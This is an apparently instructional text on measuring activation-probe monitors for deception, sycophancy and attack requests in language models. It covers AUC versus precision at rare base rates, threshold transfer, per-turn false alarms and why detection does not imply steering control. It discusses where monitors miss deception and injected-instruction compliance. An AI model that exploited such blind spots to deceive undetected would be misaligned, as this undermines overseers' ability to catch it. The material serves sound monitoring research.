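The layer, pooling method and sign of the vector should stay the same as in the original measurement. If the AUC is lower on the new data or prompts, training a probe on part of that set and testing it on the rest gives an idea of how much better a different direction could do, as in Yoo and Skapars' study.

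Two models' AUCs are comparable when the framings, test texts, code and rule for choosing the layer are the same, and when the difference holds across framings. Raw projection scores aren't comparable. The layer with the highest score is also a poor basis for comparing models, because it shifts with the choice of test items. When Noël resampled the items, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the network's depth, and by up to 83%.

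Models are also harder to compare when each writes its own responses. In their tests of prompted lying, Cooney and colleagues kept only the questions that the tested model could answer correctly. This is necessary for deciding what counts as a lie, but it gives each model a different test set, probably with harder questions for more capable models. Comparing models only on questions they all answer correctly removes part of this difference. Giving them all the same prewritten responses removes it completely, but then the test no longer measures detection of the models' own behaviour.

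To compare two models, an evaluator can subtract one model's score from the other's under each framing and look at how much the differences vary. In the table of three framings, the 7B model's score minus the 0.5B model's is 0.047, −0.028 and −0.054. The average is −0.012, with a standard error of 0.030, so these scores don't show which model ranks higher. If the differences kept varying this much, an evaluator would need about 27 independent framings to reduce the standard error to 0.01. Noël picked these three because their trends differed, so an evaluator using more typical framings might need fewer.

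## Setting an alarm threshold when the trait is rare

Even a vector that passes all the earlier tests only gives each response a score. To turn scores into alarms, an operator chooses a threshold and flags every response above it. Precision, the share of those alarms that are correct, depends on the true and false positive rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all responses that show the trait.

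### Ten thousand false alarms from an AUC of 0.98

Suppose the scores in both classes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for trait-absent responses and 3 for trait-present responses. Then d′ is 3 and the AUC is 0.98. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of trait-absent responses. It also flags about 75% of trait-present responses, because their mean is 0.67 above the threshold.

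If 100 responses in a million show the trait, this threshold gives 75 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. A stricter threshold improves precision but misses more cases.

| False positive rate | Threshold | Cases caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 75 | 9,999 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 46 | 1,000 | 4.4% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 24 | 100 | 19% |

The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

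odds that an alarm is correct = odds of the trait × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

If one response in 10,000 shows the trait, half of the alarms will be correct only if the true positive rate is about 10,000 times the false positive rate. The detector in the example reaches that ratio at a threshold of about 4.3, where it catches only 10% of cases.

Accuracy hides this problem, because a detector that never raises an alarm would be right about 99.99% of these responses. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) adds that frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore true ones. Studies outside AI often omit precision too. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), major validation studies of the tools courts use to assess defendants before trial typically report AUC but rarely precision at the thresholds in use.

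### Calibration and precision–recall curves

A score is calibrated if it can be read as a probability. For example, 80% of the responses scoring 0.8 should show the trait. Logistic regression produces numbers between 0 and 1, but they reflect the base rate in the training data. If half of the training examples showed the trait, a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. When only one response in 10,000 shows the trait, those odds must be multiplied by 1/9,999, which lowers the probability to about 1%. This assumes that responses with and without the trait otherwise look the same as they did in training. The correction keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't change the AUC.

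Raw projection scores cannot be read as probabilities until someone fits a curve to convert them, using labelled examples that were not used to extract the vector. Trained probes can also be poorly calibrated. McKenzie and colleagues sent conversations with scores near the median, rather than near 0.5, to a second model because their probe was imperfectly calibrated.

A precision–recall curve plots precision against recall (the true positive rate) at every threshold. Unlike the ROC curve, it changes with the base rate. At a recall of 75%, the detector in the example has a precision of 99% on a test set with equal classes but 0.7% on the million responses. A detector that guesses at random has a flat curve at the base rate, so the baseline for the area under a precision–recall curve is the base rate, not 0.5 as it is for the ROC curve.

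Many test sets, including McKenzie and colleagues', have equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Evaluators can still use the true and false positive rates from these sets in the odds formula, with a realistic base rate. If the base rate is unknown, they can report precision for several plausible values.

### Equal AUCs can hide unequal detectors

Three hypothetical detectors each have an AUC of 0.92. Their trait-absent scores all have a standard deviation of 1, but their trait-present scores have different spreads.

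| Standard deviation of trait-present scores | Caught at a 1% false positive rate | Caught at a 30% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 98% |
| 1 | 37% | 93% |
| 2 | 66% | 90% |

When trait-present scores are widely spread, many are higher than almost all trait-absent scores, but some are far lower. The detector in the last row is the best choice for a monitor that must rarely raise false alarms, while the one in the first row is best as a first filter that passes its alarms to a more careful check.

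In Bajwa and Poesio's tests on arithmetic questions, the last-token difference of means had an AUC of 0.879 and caught 20% of sycophantic replies at a 1% false positive rate. The attention probe had nearly the same AUC, 0.861, but caught only 5%. For high-stakes conversations, mean-pooled logistic regression had a higher AUC than the attention probe (0.774 against 0.755) but caught fewer cases (5.1% against 7.3%).

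Their best deception detector on the combined out-of-distribution data had an AUC of 0.722 and caught 7.5% of deceptive cases at the same 1% false-positive rate. If the scores for deceptive and non-deceptive cases were normally distributed with equal spreads, that AUC would give 6.8%, so the modest AUC is enough to explain the result.

A change in training can also affect the two measures differently. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from 1 to 10 positive examples. They compared training on equal numbers of positives and negatives with training on many more negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). The table shows the average effect of the extra negatives on the five probes with the highest AUCs.

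| Test data | Change in AUC | Change in recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spam emails, as in training | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Dishonest answers from MASK, as in training | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | +0.012 | −0.031 |

The extra negatives raised AUC slightly more for dishonesty than for spam emails, but they raised recall much less. On text messages, they raised AUC but lowered recall, so an evaluator who looked only at AUC would have preferred the probe that catches less spam at this false positive rate.

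A probe can also perform better at the alarm threshold even though its AUC is lower. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a small Llama model would refuse a request, then changed the training to maximise only the part of the area under the ROC curve where the false positive rate is below 10%. AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold meant to allow at most 10% false alarms, detection rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This result is exploratory because Gao had already seen the test results. With a similar probe aimed at a 5% rate, detection fell from 72% to 57%.

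### A 1% false positive rate on which data?

Bajwa and Poesio count a false positive when the detector flags an honest answer in a scenario that also has a deceptive one. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) instead set their threshold using ordinary chats unrelated to deception, and reported high recall. Lies are usually easier to distinguish from ordinary chats than from honest answers given under pressure to lie.

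A detector's recall at a 1% false positive rate can depend heavily on which non-deceptive text is used to measure that rate. Suppose, as an invented example, that ordinary chats have a mean score of 0, honest answers in role-play 2 and deceptive answers 4, all with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold that flags 1% of ordinary chats catches 95% of deceptive answers, but it also flags 37% of the honest role-play answers. Raising the threshold until it flags only 1% of those honest answers reduces recall to 37%.

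The choice of test data accounts for only part of the difference between the two studies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, which used activations from a much larger model, also had a far higher AUC on Roleplaying.

The right data for setting a threshold are the kind the monitor will see in use. If a million responses include 990,000 ordinary chats and 10,000 honest role-play answers, the lower threshold in the example raises 9,900 false alarms on the chats and about 3,700 on the role-play. Role-play then accounts for 27% of the false alarms, though it is only 1% of the traffic.

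Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, measured this kind of difference in probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. At a single threshold, the probe they selected for further experiments flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.7% of short, harmless questions about cybersecurity, and 11.5% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity. Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, as these cybersecurity examples do, are called hard negatives.

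### When the threshold doesn't transfer

Adding the same amount to every score leaves the AUC unchanged but can make an existing threshold unsuitable. In the example with a d′ of 3, the AUC stays at 0.98 if every score on new data shifts by 1. If the scores are higher by 1, the old threshold of 2.33 catches 95% of trait-present responses instead of 75%, but its false positive rate rises from 1% to 9%. If they are lower by 1, it catches only 37%, and its false positive rate falls to 0.04%.

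Schwarz set each harmfulness vector's threshold at the fifth percentile of scores from 100 harmful requests, to catch about 95% of such requests. On new requests of the same broad kind, the thresholds caught 94–98% of the harmful ones and flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless ones. On the main set of matched pairs, the unchanged thresholds caught 94–100% of the harmful requests but flagged 69–99% of the legitimate ones.

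AUC also fell on those pairs, so the vectors ranked the requests less well. Choosing new thresholds on some of the pairs still gave an average error of 23–33% on the others, counting missed and wrongly flagged requests equally.

The covariance-corrected vectors are a clearer example of a threshold failing while the ranking remains good. Their AUCs on the same matched pairs were 0.943 to 0.974. On the data used to set their thresholds, they flagged one of 479 harmless requests (0.2%). On the matched pairs, the same thresholds caught 87–97% of harmful requests but also flagged 13–26% of legitimate ones.

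A transferred threshold can also miss too many harmful requests. Schwarz trained logistic regression and two kinds of nonlinear classifier on the original data and set their thresholds by the same rule. On the matched pairs, these classifiers flagged at most 21% of legitimate requests but caught only 20–67% of harmful ones.

Gao found a similar failure in probes that predict whether an AI agent will obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. The agent attempted each task ten times, and a task counted as a false alarm if the probe flagged any safe attempt. The threshold was meant to keep false alarms below 10% of tasks, but the activation probe raised them on 14 of 75 (18.7%). If the new tasks had resembled those used to set the threshold, there would have been about a 0.2% chance of a rate this high.

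When the trait is rare, an operator can check for excess false alarms without labelling the new data. If one response in 10,000 shows the trait, true alarms add at most 0.01 percentage points to the share of responses flagged, so that share nearly equals the false positive rate. The operator still needs labelled examples of the trait to estimate how many real cases the monitor misses.

### How many negatives a low rate requires

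With 100 trait-absent examples, a 1% false positive rate means one false alarm. Bajwa and Poesio therefore give no recall at this rate for test sets with fewer than 100 such examples, including AI Liar. But even 100 are too few for a precise estimate, because one false alarm in 100 is compatible with a true rate from 0.03% to 5.4%. Schwarz found no false alarms on 250 harmless prompts, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%.

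Gao gives a formula for the smallest number of negatives that can support a threshold. Suppose the operator uses the highest score among *m* independent negatives. If a threshold has a true false positive rate of α, the probability that all *m* negatives fall at or below it is (1 − α)^*m*. For 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than α, this probability must be at most 0.05, so

*m* ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

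Limiting the false-alarm rate to 5% requires 59 negatives, a 1% limit requires 299, and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995. One of Gao's experiments had only 23 independent negatives, too few even for a 10% limit. In that case, Gao's procedure sets no threshold, so the monitor raises no alarms, and the absence of false alarms is not evidence that the monitor is good.

These minimums lead to cautious thresholds. A threshold set at the highest score among 299 negatives has a false positive rate of about 0.33% on average. For the detector with a d′ of 3, this threshold reduces recall from 75% to about 61%. With more negatives, the operator can set the threshold at a lower-ranked score and keep the same confidence.

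The negatives also have to be independent and resemble the deployment data.

### False alarms over tokens and turns

A monitor that checks every turn of a conversation has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each turn has a false positive rate *p* and the turns are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in *n* turns is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Gao calculates that a 5% rate per turn gives a 22.6% chance of a false alarm over five turns, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty. Keeping that chance to 1% over twenty turns would require a rate of about 0.05% per turn.

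Turns in one conversation usually aren't independent. If the same harmless feature raises the score in every turn, the false alarms cluster in a few conversations, so fewer conversations are wrongly flagged than if the turns were independent. Without knowing how the turns are related, we can say only that the false alarm rate per conversation lies between *p* and *np*, where *p* is the rate per turn and *n* is the number of turns.

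Measuring the false-alarm rate directly is safer. The operator takes the highest score in each harmless conversation and sets the threshold from those maxima. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) does this with a tenth of its harmless conversations, setting the threshold so that 10% of their maxima exceed it, and evaluates the monitor on the rest. For comparison, it also reports results with thresholds chosen on the evaluation data, which can make a monitor look better than it is.

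*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) shows how much detection can fall when the limit on false alarms applies to whole episodes. Its probe is meant to raise an alarm before an AI agent leaks information. With a threshold that flagged about 5% of individual calls to the model in ordinary episodes, the probe caught most of the leaking calls in the development data, but it also raised at least one alarm in a sizeable share of the episodes where the agent refused to leak. When the threshold instead flagged about 5% of ordinary episodes, the probe caught only about a third of leaking episodes before the first leak.

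The same problem occurs within a single text when a monitor uses the highest token score. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds on short prompts and tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. One probe, which adds up the highest scores along 20 learned directions, flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts but 82.1% of ordinary long ones.

Averaging over all tokens caused the opposite problem. A linear probe that averaged this way flagged only 0.5% of ordinary long prompts, but it missed 99% of long prompts that contained an attack, because the harmless text diluted the signal. The probe the team selected averages the scores in windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts and missed 3% of the long prompts that contained an attack.

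### How developers set thresholds

Google DeepMind has deployed activation probes in versions of Gemini available to users, informed by experiments by Kramár and colleagues. In those experiments, the researchers chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on hard negatives. These weights reflect how rare attacks are and how much the team wanted to avoid flagging ordinary users. The thresholds used in the product may differ from the published ones.

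With these weights, a drop of one percentage point in the false positive rate on ordinary traffic offsets a rise of ten percentage points in the share of attacks missed in one dataset. The weights apply to rates, so the relative importance of individual errors depends on the base rate of attacks. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, ordinary prompts outnumber attacks by about 10,000 to 1, and the 10-to-1 weighting treats one missed attack as being as bad as about 1,000 false alarms. An operator who disagrees with that trade-off should change the weights.

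At the resulting threshold, the selected probe missed 8.6% of short attacks, 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of jailbreak defences for Claude models, fixes the false alarm rate instead. It sets each detector's threshold to allow refusals of 0.1% of WildChat conversations, or 1,000 per million. Using the same rate makes detectors easier to compare, but their errors can still differ by type of request. The activation probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did.

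A developer can also use two thresholds instead of one. Kramár and colleagues tested a system that clears prompts scoring below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either detector alone, although the uncertainty was large.

McKenzie and colleagues also treat their probe as a first filter. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model they tested. They conclude that probes and most of the language models could not be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They argue that a false positive rate of 20–40% could be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a further check. The probe detects far more cases at those rates.

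The benefit of a second check depends on whether the two detectors make the same mistakes. Suppose a second detector, which catches 90% of real cases and flags 1% of the others, checks the 75 true and 10,000 false alarms from the opening example. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, about 68 true and 100 false alarms remain, and precision rises from 0.7% to 40%. If the same misleading wording triggers both detectors, many more false alarms will remain. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that a probe and a separate classifier made more independent errors than two separate classifiers did, which is a reason to combine different kinds of detectors.

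## Why a good detector may not control the behaviour

A vector that reliably detects deception may not help an operator prevent it. Many vectors that detect a trait have little effect on it when used to steer the model, and some push the model the wrong way. Even if a vector separates deceptive from honest responses well, the model may not use it to choose between them, so pushing activations the other way may not make the model honest. Sometimes the same vector does work for both detection and control. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues took a difference of means between harmful and harmless requests and found that models stopped refusing when they removed that direction from the models' activations.

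### Information that later layers don't use

Later layers don't necessarily use everything in the residual stream, so a vector can detect information that has no influence on what the model writes.

Suppose that activations have two coordinates and that later layers use only the second to choose between an honest and a deceptive answer. Activations average (0, 0) for honest responses and (2, 1) for deceptive ones. Within each class, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8.

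| Vector | AUC | Change in the second coordinate when added |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.92 | 0 |
| (2, −1), the Fisher discriminant | 0.94 | −1 |
| (2, 1), the difference of means | 0.89 | +1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.76 | +1 |
| (−2, 1) | 0.06 | +1 |

The vector (1, 0) detects deception well, but adding it does not change the model's behaviour. The Fisher discriminant is the best detector, but adding it makes the model less deceptive because its weight on the second coordinate is negative. The weight is negative because the two coordinates share most of their random variation, so subtracting one from the other cancels noise. The difference of means is a slightly worse detector, but adding it makes the model more deceptive, because it includes every difference between the classes, whether or not the model uses it.

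This may help explain a pattern that Bajwa and Poesio draw from earlier studies, in which logistic regression works best for detection and the difference of means works best for steering.

### Measuring the effect of steering

In a steering test, researchers add a multiple of the vector to the model's activations while it responds to prompts and check whether the trait becomes stronger. They usually have a judge model rate both the trait and the coherence of the text, because a large multiple can degrade the writing.

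Bajwa and Poesio steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three kinds of vector: the mean-pooled difference of means, mean-pooled logistic regression and the attention probe. They scaled each vector so that a coefficient of 1 equalled the distance between the two classes' averages, and tried seven coefficients from −2 to 2. For each setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 24 responses from 1 to 10, once for the trait and once for coherence.

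They also used the normalised indirect effect (NIE), adapted from work by Marks and Tegmark, which measures how steering changes the model's judgement of a transcript. The model reads a transcript and a question such as whether the assistant was deceptive. The researchers record the probability of "YES" minus the probability of "NO", without generating any text. If *D* is the average of this difference over a set of transcripts, then

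NIE = (*D* for steered trait-absent transcripts − *D* for trait-absent transcripts) / (*D* for trait-present transcripts − *D* for trait-absent transcripts)

For example, if *D* is −0.6 for honest transcripts, 0.4 for deceptive ones and −0.1 for honest ones under steering, the NIE is 0.5/1.0 = 0.5, meaning that steering has moved the model's judgement halfway from one class to the other. An NIE of 0 means no effect, a negative value means a shift in the wrong direction, and a value above 1 means a shift larger than the gap between the classes. If the model barely distinguishes the two classes without steering, the denominator is close to zero, so a tiny shift produces a large NIE.

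### A change of judgement without a change of behaviour

The table summarises Bajwa and Poesio's results on out-of-distribution data.

| Trait | Best detector (AUC) | Best steering vector by NIE | Judge's rating of the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Mean-pooled logistic regression (0.722) | Difference of means | Changed by at most 1.4 points |
| High stakes | Mean-pooled logistic regression (0.774) | Difference of means | Rose from 1.67 to 2.38 at most |
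| Sycophancy | Last-token difference of means (0.879) | Attention probe | Stayed near 1, apart from one jump to 9.42 |

The results for deception and high stakes fit the pattern from earlier studies, but those for sycophancy reverse it. However, Bajwa and Poesio never steered with the last-token difference of means. Of the three vectors they tested for both detection and steering, the attention probe was best at both for sycophancy. Averaging over tokens dilutes the difference between the sycophancy replies, which weakens the other two vectors at both tasks. The reversal may therefore come from the pooling and the data, as Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge.

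Detection and steering also used vectors from different sets of layers. Detection used layer 12 for deception, 20 for high stakes and 19 for sycophancy. Steering used layers 11–15 for deception and 6–10 for the other two, with a separate vector for each layer. Bajwa and Poesio chose these layers by the NIE of the difference of means, which gave that method a slight advantage.

For high stakes, steering shifted the model's judgement strongly but had little effect on its behaviour in real conversations. There, the difference of means at a coefficient of 2 had an NIE of 1.34, meaning that it shifted the model's judgement by more than the whole gap between the classes. Yet the judge's rating of the model's own replies rose by only 0.7 points. On prompts like those in the extraction data, the same method raised the rating from 4.08 to 7.54, so its effect on behaviour didn't carry over to the new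 data.

For sycophancy, the judge's rating and the NIE gave opposite results. At a coefficient of 1, the difference of means raised the judge's sycophancy rating on arithmetic questions from about 1 to 9.42, while the NIE was −0.92. Coherence fell from 9.21 at a coefficient of 0.5 to 4.17 at a coefficient of 1. A broken reply that mostly repeated the user's claim could be rated high for sycophancy and low for coherence. Bajwa and Poesio did not compare their judge with human raters, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the rise in the sycophancy rating.

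### Does separation predict steering?

If models used the directions that separate a trait best, behaviours with better separation should be easier to steer. Bas and Novak (2025) tested this in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including punctuation habits, talking like a pirate, deception and impersonating Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they extracted a difference of means at layer 15 from 200 examples and added it at the same layer. GPT-4.1 then rated how strongly the responses showed the behaviour. Separation did not predict the average rating (r = −0.045, p = 0.756). The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so the result rules out a strong relationship but not a weak one.

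Bas and Novak describe separation both as a difference in activations and as a difference in trait expression, so it is unclear which they correlated with the ratings. A difference in trait expression would not measure the vector at all, and a difference in activations would be closer to the raw gap, which predicts AUC poorly.

Their measure of success is the rating under steering, not the increase over the unsteered model, so a useless vector can score well if the model already shows the behaviour.

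Bas and Novak used only layer 15, which further limits their conclusion. In the instruction-tuned version of this model, Bajwa and Poesio found that steering for high stakes and sycophancy was strongest at layers 6–10, so layer 15 may be a poor place to steer many of the 50 behaviours, even if it separates them well. Bas and Novak suggest that trying several layers might help with the behaviours that seemed unsteerable. Their result shows that one measure of separation, at one layer of one model, did not predict how well steering worked.

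Other studies did find a relationship. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, d′ along the difference of means predicted steering success across 36 datasets. Bhattarai and Alhanai also found that separation predicts steering. They define success as the slope of a line relating the steering coefficient to the model's preference for the answer that shows the trait over the one that doesn't. A vector can shift this preference without noticeably changing the longer responses that Bas and Novak's judge rated, so the different measures may explain part of the disagreement.

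Zeng and colleagues audited a wider set of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, including empathy in a clinician, patience in a teacher and resourcefulness in an AI agent. For 32 of the traits, a regression on the full vectors predicted steering results for held-out traits with a rank correlation of 0.58 to 0.61. Simple thresholds on hand-picked features of the vectors did less well. A vector's geometry therefore helps predict whether it will steer the model, but not well enough to replace a steering test.

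Zeng and colleagues recommend first measuring how strongly the model shows the trait without steering. A trait that already scores at least 70 out of 100 has little room to increase. All nine agent traits scored this high in both models, and steering gpt-oss-20b towards humour lowered its humour rating by 27 points. A small steering effect can therefore mean that the model shows the trait by default. In that case, the small effect is not evidence against the detector.

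This simple check gave the same classification as the full steering test for 92.5% of traits in Qwen3-8B and 88.5% in gpt-oss-20b. Part of this agreement arises because the full classification uses the same cutoff of 70. The audit included no random vectors, so some steering effects may not be specific to the trait.

### Detecting false answers without correcting them

The clearest failures of steering involve hallucination, where a model states something false as if it were fact. Roy and colleagues used probes to detect wrong answers to trivia questions, with modest accuracy, and also tried to correct those answers by steering. In each of seven models, they computed a difference-of-means vector at the layer where the probe worked best and added it at six strengths just before the model began to answer. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any wrong answers.

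Roy and colleagues suggest that the direction may correlate with hallucination without causing it, or that steering at one layer and one position may be too crude. Another possibility is that the model never learned some of the reference answers. A response had to match the reference answer to count as corrected, and no steering direction can supply an answer the model never learned.

The result of exactly zero is also suspicious because it held even when the models sampled their answers at random, which should have made some wrong answers right by luck. An evaluator who gets such a result should check whether the intervention changed the model's output at all.

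Getting a model to abstain is a more realistic goal than getting it to know the answer. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards an "unknown" direction on PopQA, another set of factual questions. This turned errors into abstentions, much more readily when the model had been uncertain than when it had been confident. In two of their three models, steering with the probe's direction had almost as strong an effect as steering with the difference of means.

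In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented places, including a question about the capital of "Norlandia". The difference-of-means vector separated the two kinds of question with an AUC of 1.000, but adding it made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. A vector built from the output weights of cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%. Both vectors detected invented places almost perfectly, even though they were nearly at right angles (cosine 0.11), which means that many different directions can detect the same thing.

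Galeone and colleagues also describe a vector that both detected and controlled a behaviour. It distinguished responses that wrapped data in code formatting from those that didn't, and adding it removed the formatting from every response. None of 100 random directions had this effect.

The difference may depend on how directly a concept affects the model's next word. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the middle layer of a similar Gemma model represented factual concepts, but not in a form aligned with the model's output, and that steering there had no effect. A measure of how accessible a concept was to the output predicted the size of the steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. But Galeone and colleagues warn against relying on the angle between a detecting vector and a steering vector, because in their data it was close to 90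 degrees for both steerable and unsteerable behaviours.

### How much a random push achieves

A steering effect needs a comparison with null directions, just as an AUC does. In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested a difference-of-means vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. Random vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts, so Luo and colleagues scaled every direction until it changed the model's word probabilities on unrelated prompts by about the same amount.

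The real vector raised the model's score for resisting sycophancy by 4.23. Isotropic random directions raised it by 1.12 on average, 26.5% as much. Almost any direction produces some increase, so testing only the real vector would have overstated the effect specific to it. None of the 320 isotropic directions raised the score as much as the real vector, nor did any of 320 directions drawn from the eight along which activations vary most.

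The vector's effect was not clearly larger than those in the third null, for which Luo and colleagues randomly flipped the signs of the pairs' differences. Four of the 320 flipped vectors had a larger effect, which gave an adjusted p-value of 0.016, above the study's threshold of 0.01. But those four vectors had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with the real one, so they pointed in largely the same direction.

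Luo and colleagues show how to predict this problem without running the model. If *dᵢ* is the activation difference of pair *i* and *u* is the real vector scaled to length 1, the standard deviation of the cosine between flipped and real vectors is approximately

*A* = (root mean square of *dᵢ* · *u*) / (root mean square length of *dᵢ*)

Here *A* was 0.61 and the observed standard deviation was 0.58. Averaging over *n* pairs divides both the flipped vector's component along *u* and its total length by √*n*, so their ratio does not depend on *n* and collecting more pairs does not help. When *A* is large, failing to beat this null is weak evidence against the vector.

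Directions more than 70 degrees away from the real sycophancy vector (a cosine of about 0.3) still had 73% of its steering effect. A strong steering effect therefore doesn't show that one particular direction is the model's representation of sycophancy.

Luo and colleagues also tested what the vector changed in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using 64 facts, each with one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They scored each model in two ways, which gave four comparisons. The vector improved the results in all four when the user was wrong, but worsened them in three when the user was right. In those three, it seems to have made the model oppose the user whatever the facts, which a test with only mistaken users would have missed.

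### What a monitor needs

A monitor only has to predict a trait, and it can do so from activations that don't cause the trait. A failed steering test therefore does not refute a detector that works on labelled examples. On AI Liar, for example, Bajwa and Poesio's mean-pooled logistic regression had an AUC above 0.95, but steering with it shifted the model's judgement slightly in the wrong direction.

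A monitor reads unsteered activations, so it doesn't need a high NIE. Bajwa and Poesio still suggest that the NIE is the more relevant steering measure for a monitor, because it measures how the model perceives a transcript.

Anyone who plans to use the vector to change behaviour needs causal evidence from a test that matches the intended change. Bajwa and Poesio tried only to induce traits in examples that lacked them, whereas a developer would usually want to suppress a trait that the model is showing. Anyone who claims that a vector reveals *how* a model deceives also needs causal evidence, which a high AUC cannot provide.

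Causal evidence can also be useful for monitoring a model that is likely to change. In the two-coordinate example, further training might remove the difference in the first coordinate but leave the deception intact. The vector (1, 0) would then stop working, while (0, 1) would detect deception as well as before. A vector that tracks something the model uses to produce the trait may therefore be more robust, although the model could also start producing the trait in another way. Measuring the AUC again on the changed model tests more directly whether the vector still works.

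Successful steering also doesn't show that a vector is a good detector. In the same example, the vectors (2, 1), (0, 1) and (−2, 1) steer identically, because each adds 1 to the only coordinate that later layers use. But their AUCs as detectors are 0.89, 0.76 and 0.06.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) give the general argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. When α is small, adding α*v* to the activations changes the output by approximately α*Jv*, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to each activation coordinate. If *Jv*₀ = 0 for some other vector *v*₀, then adding *v* + *v*₀ has approximately the same effect as adding *v*. But the two vectors give different projection scores, because *v*₀ adds its own dot product with the activation.

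Venkatesh and Kurapath added random directions at right angles to the vectors for five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The steered text barely changed, with average differences of 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. This test is only demanding if the added direction is long compared with the original vector, since a short addition would make little difference anyway. But the mathematical argument doesn't depend on the experiment. It means that even a vector that steers perfectly still needs an AUC from labelled, unsteered responses before anyone uses it as a monitor.
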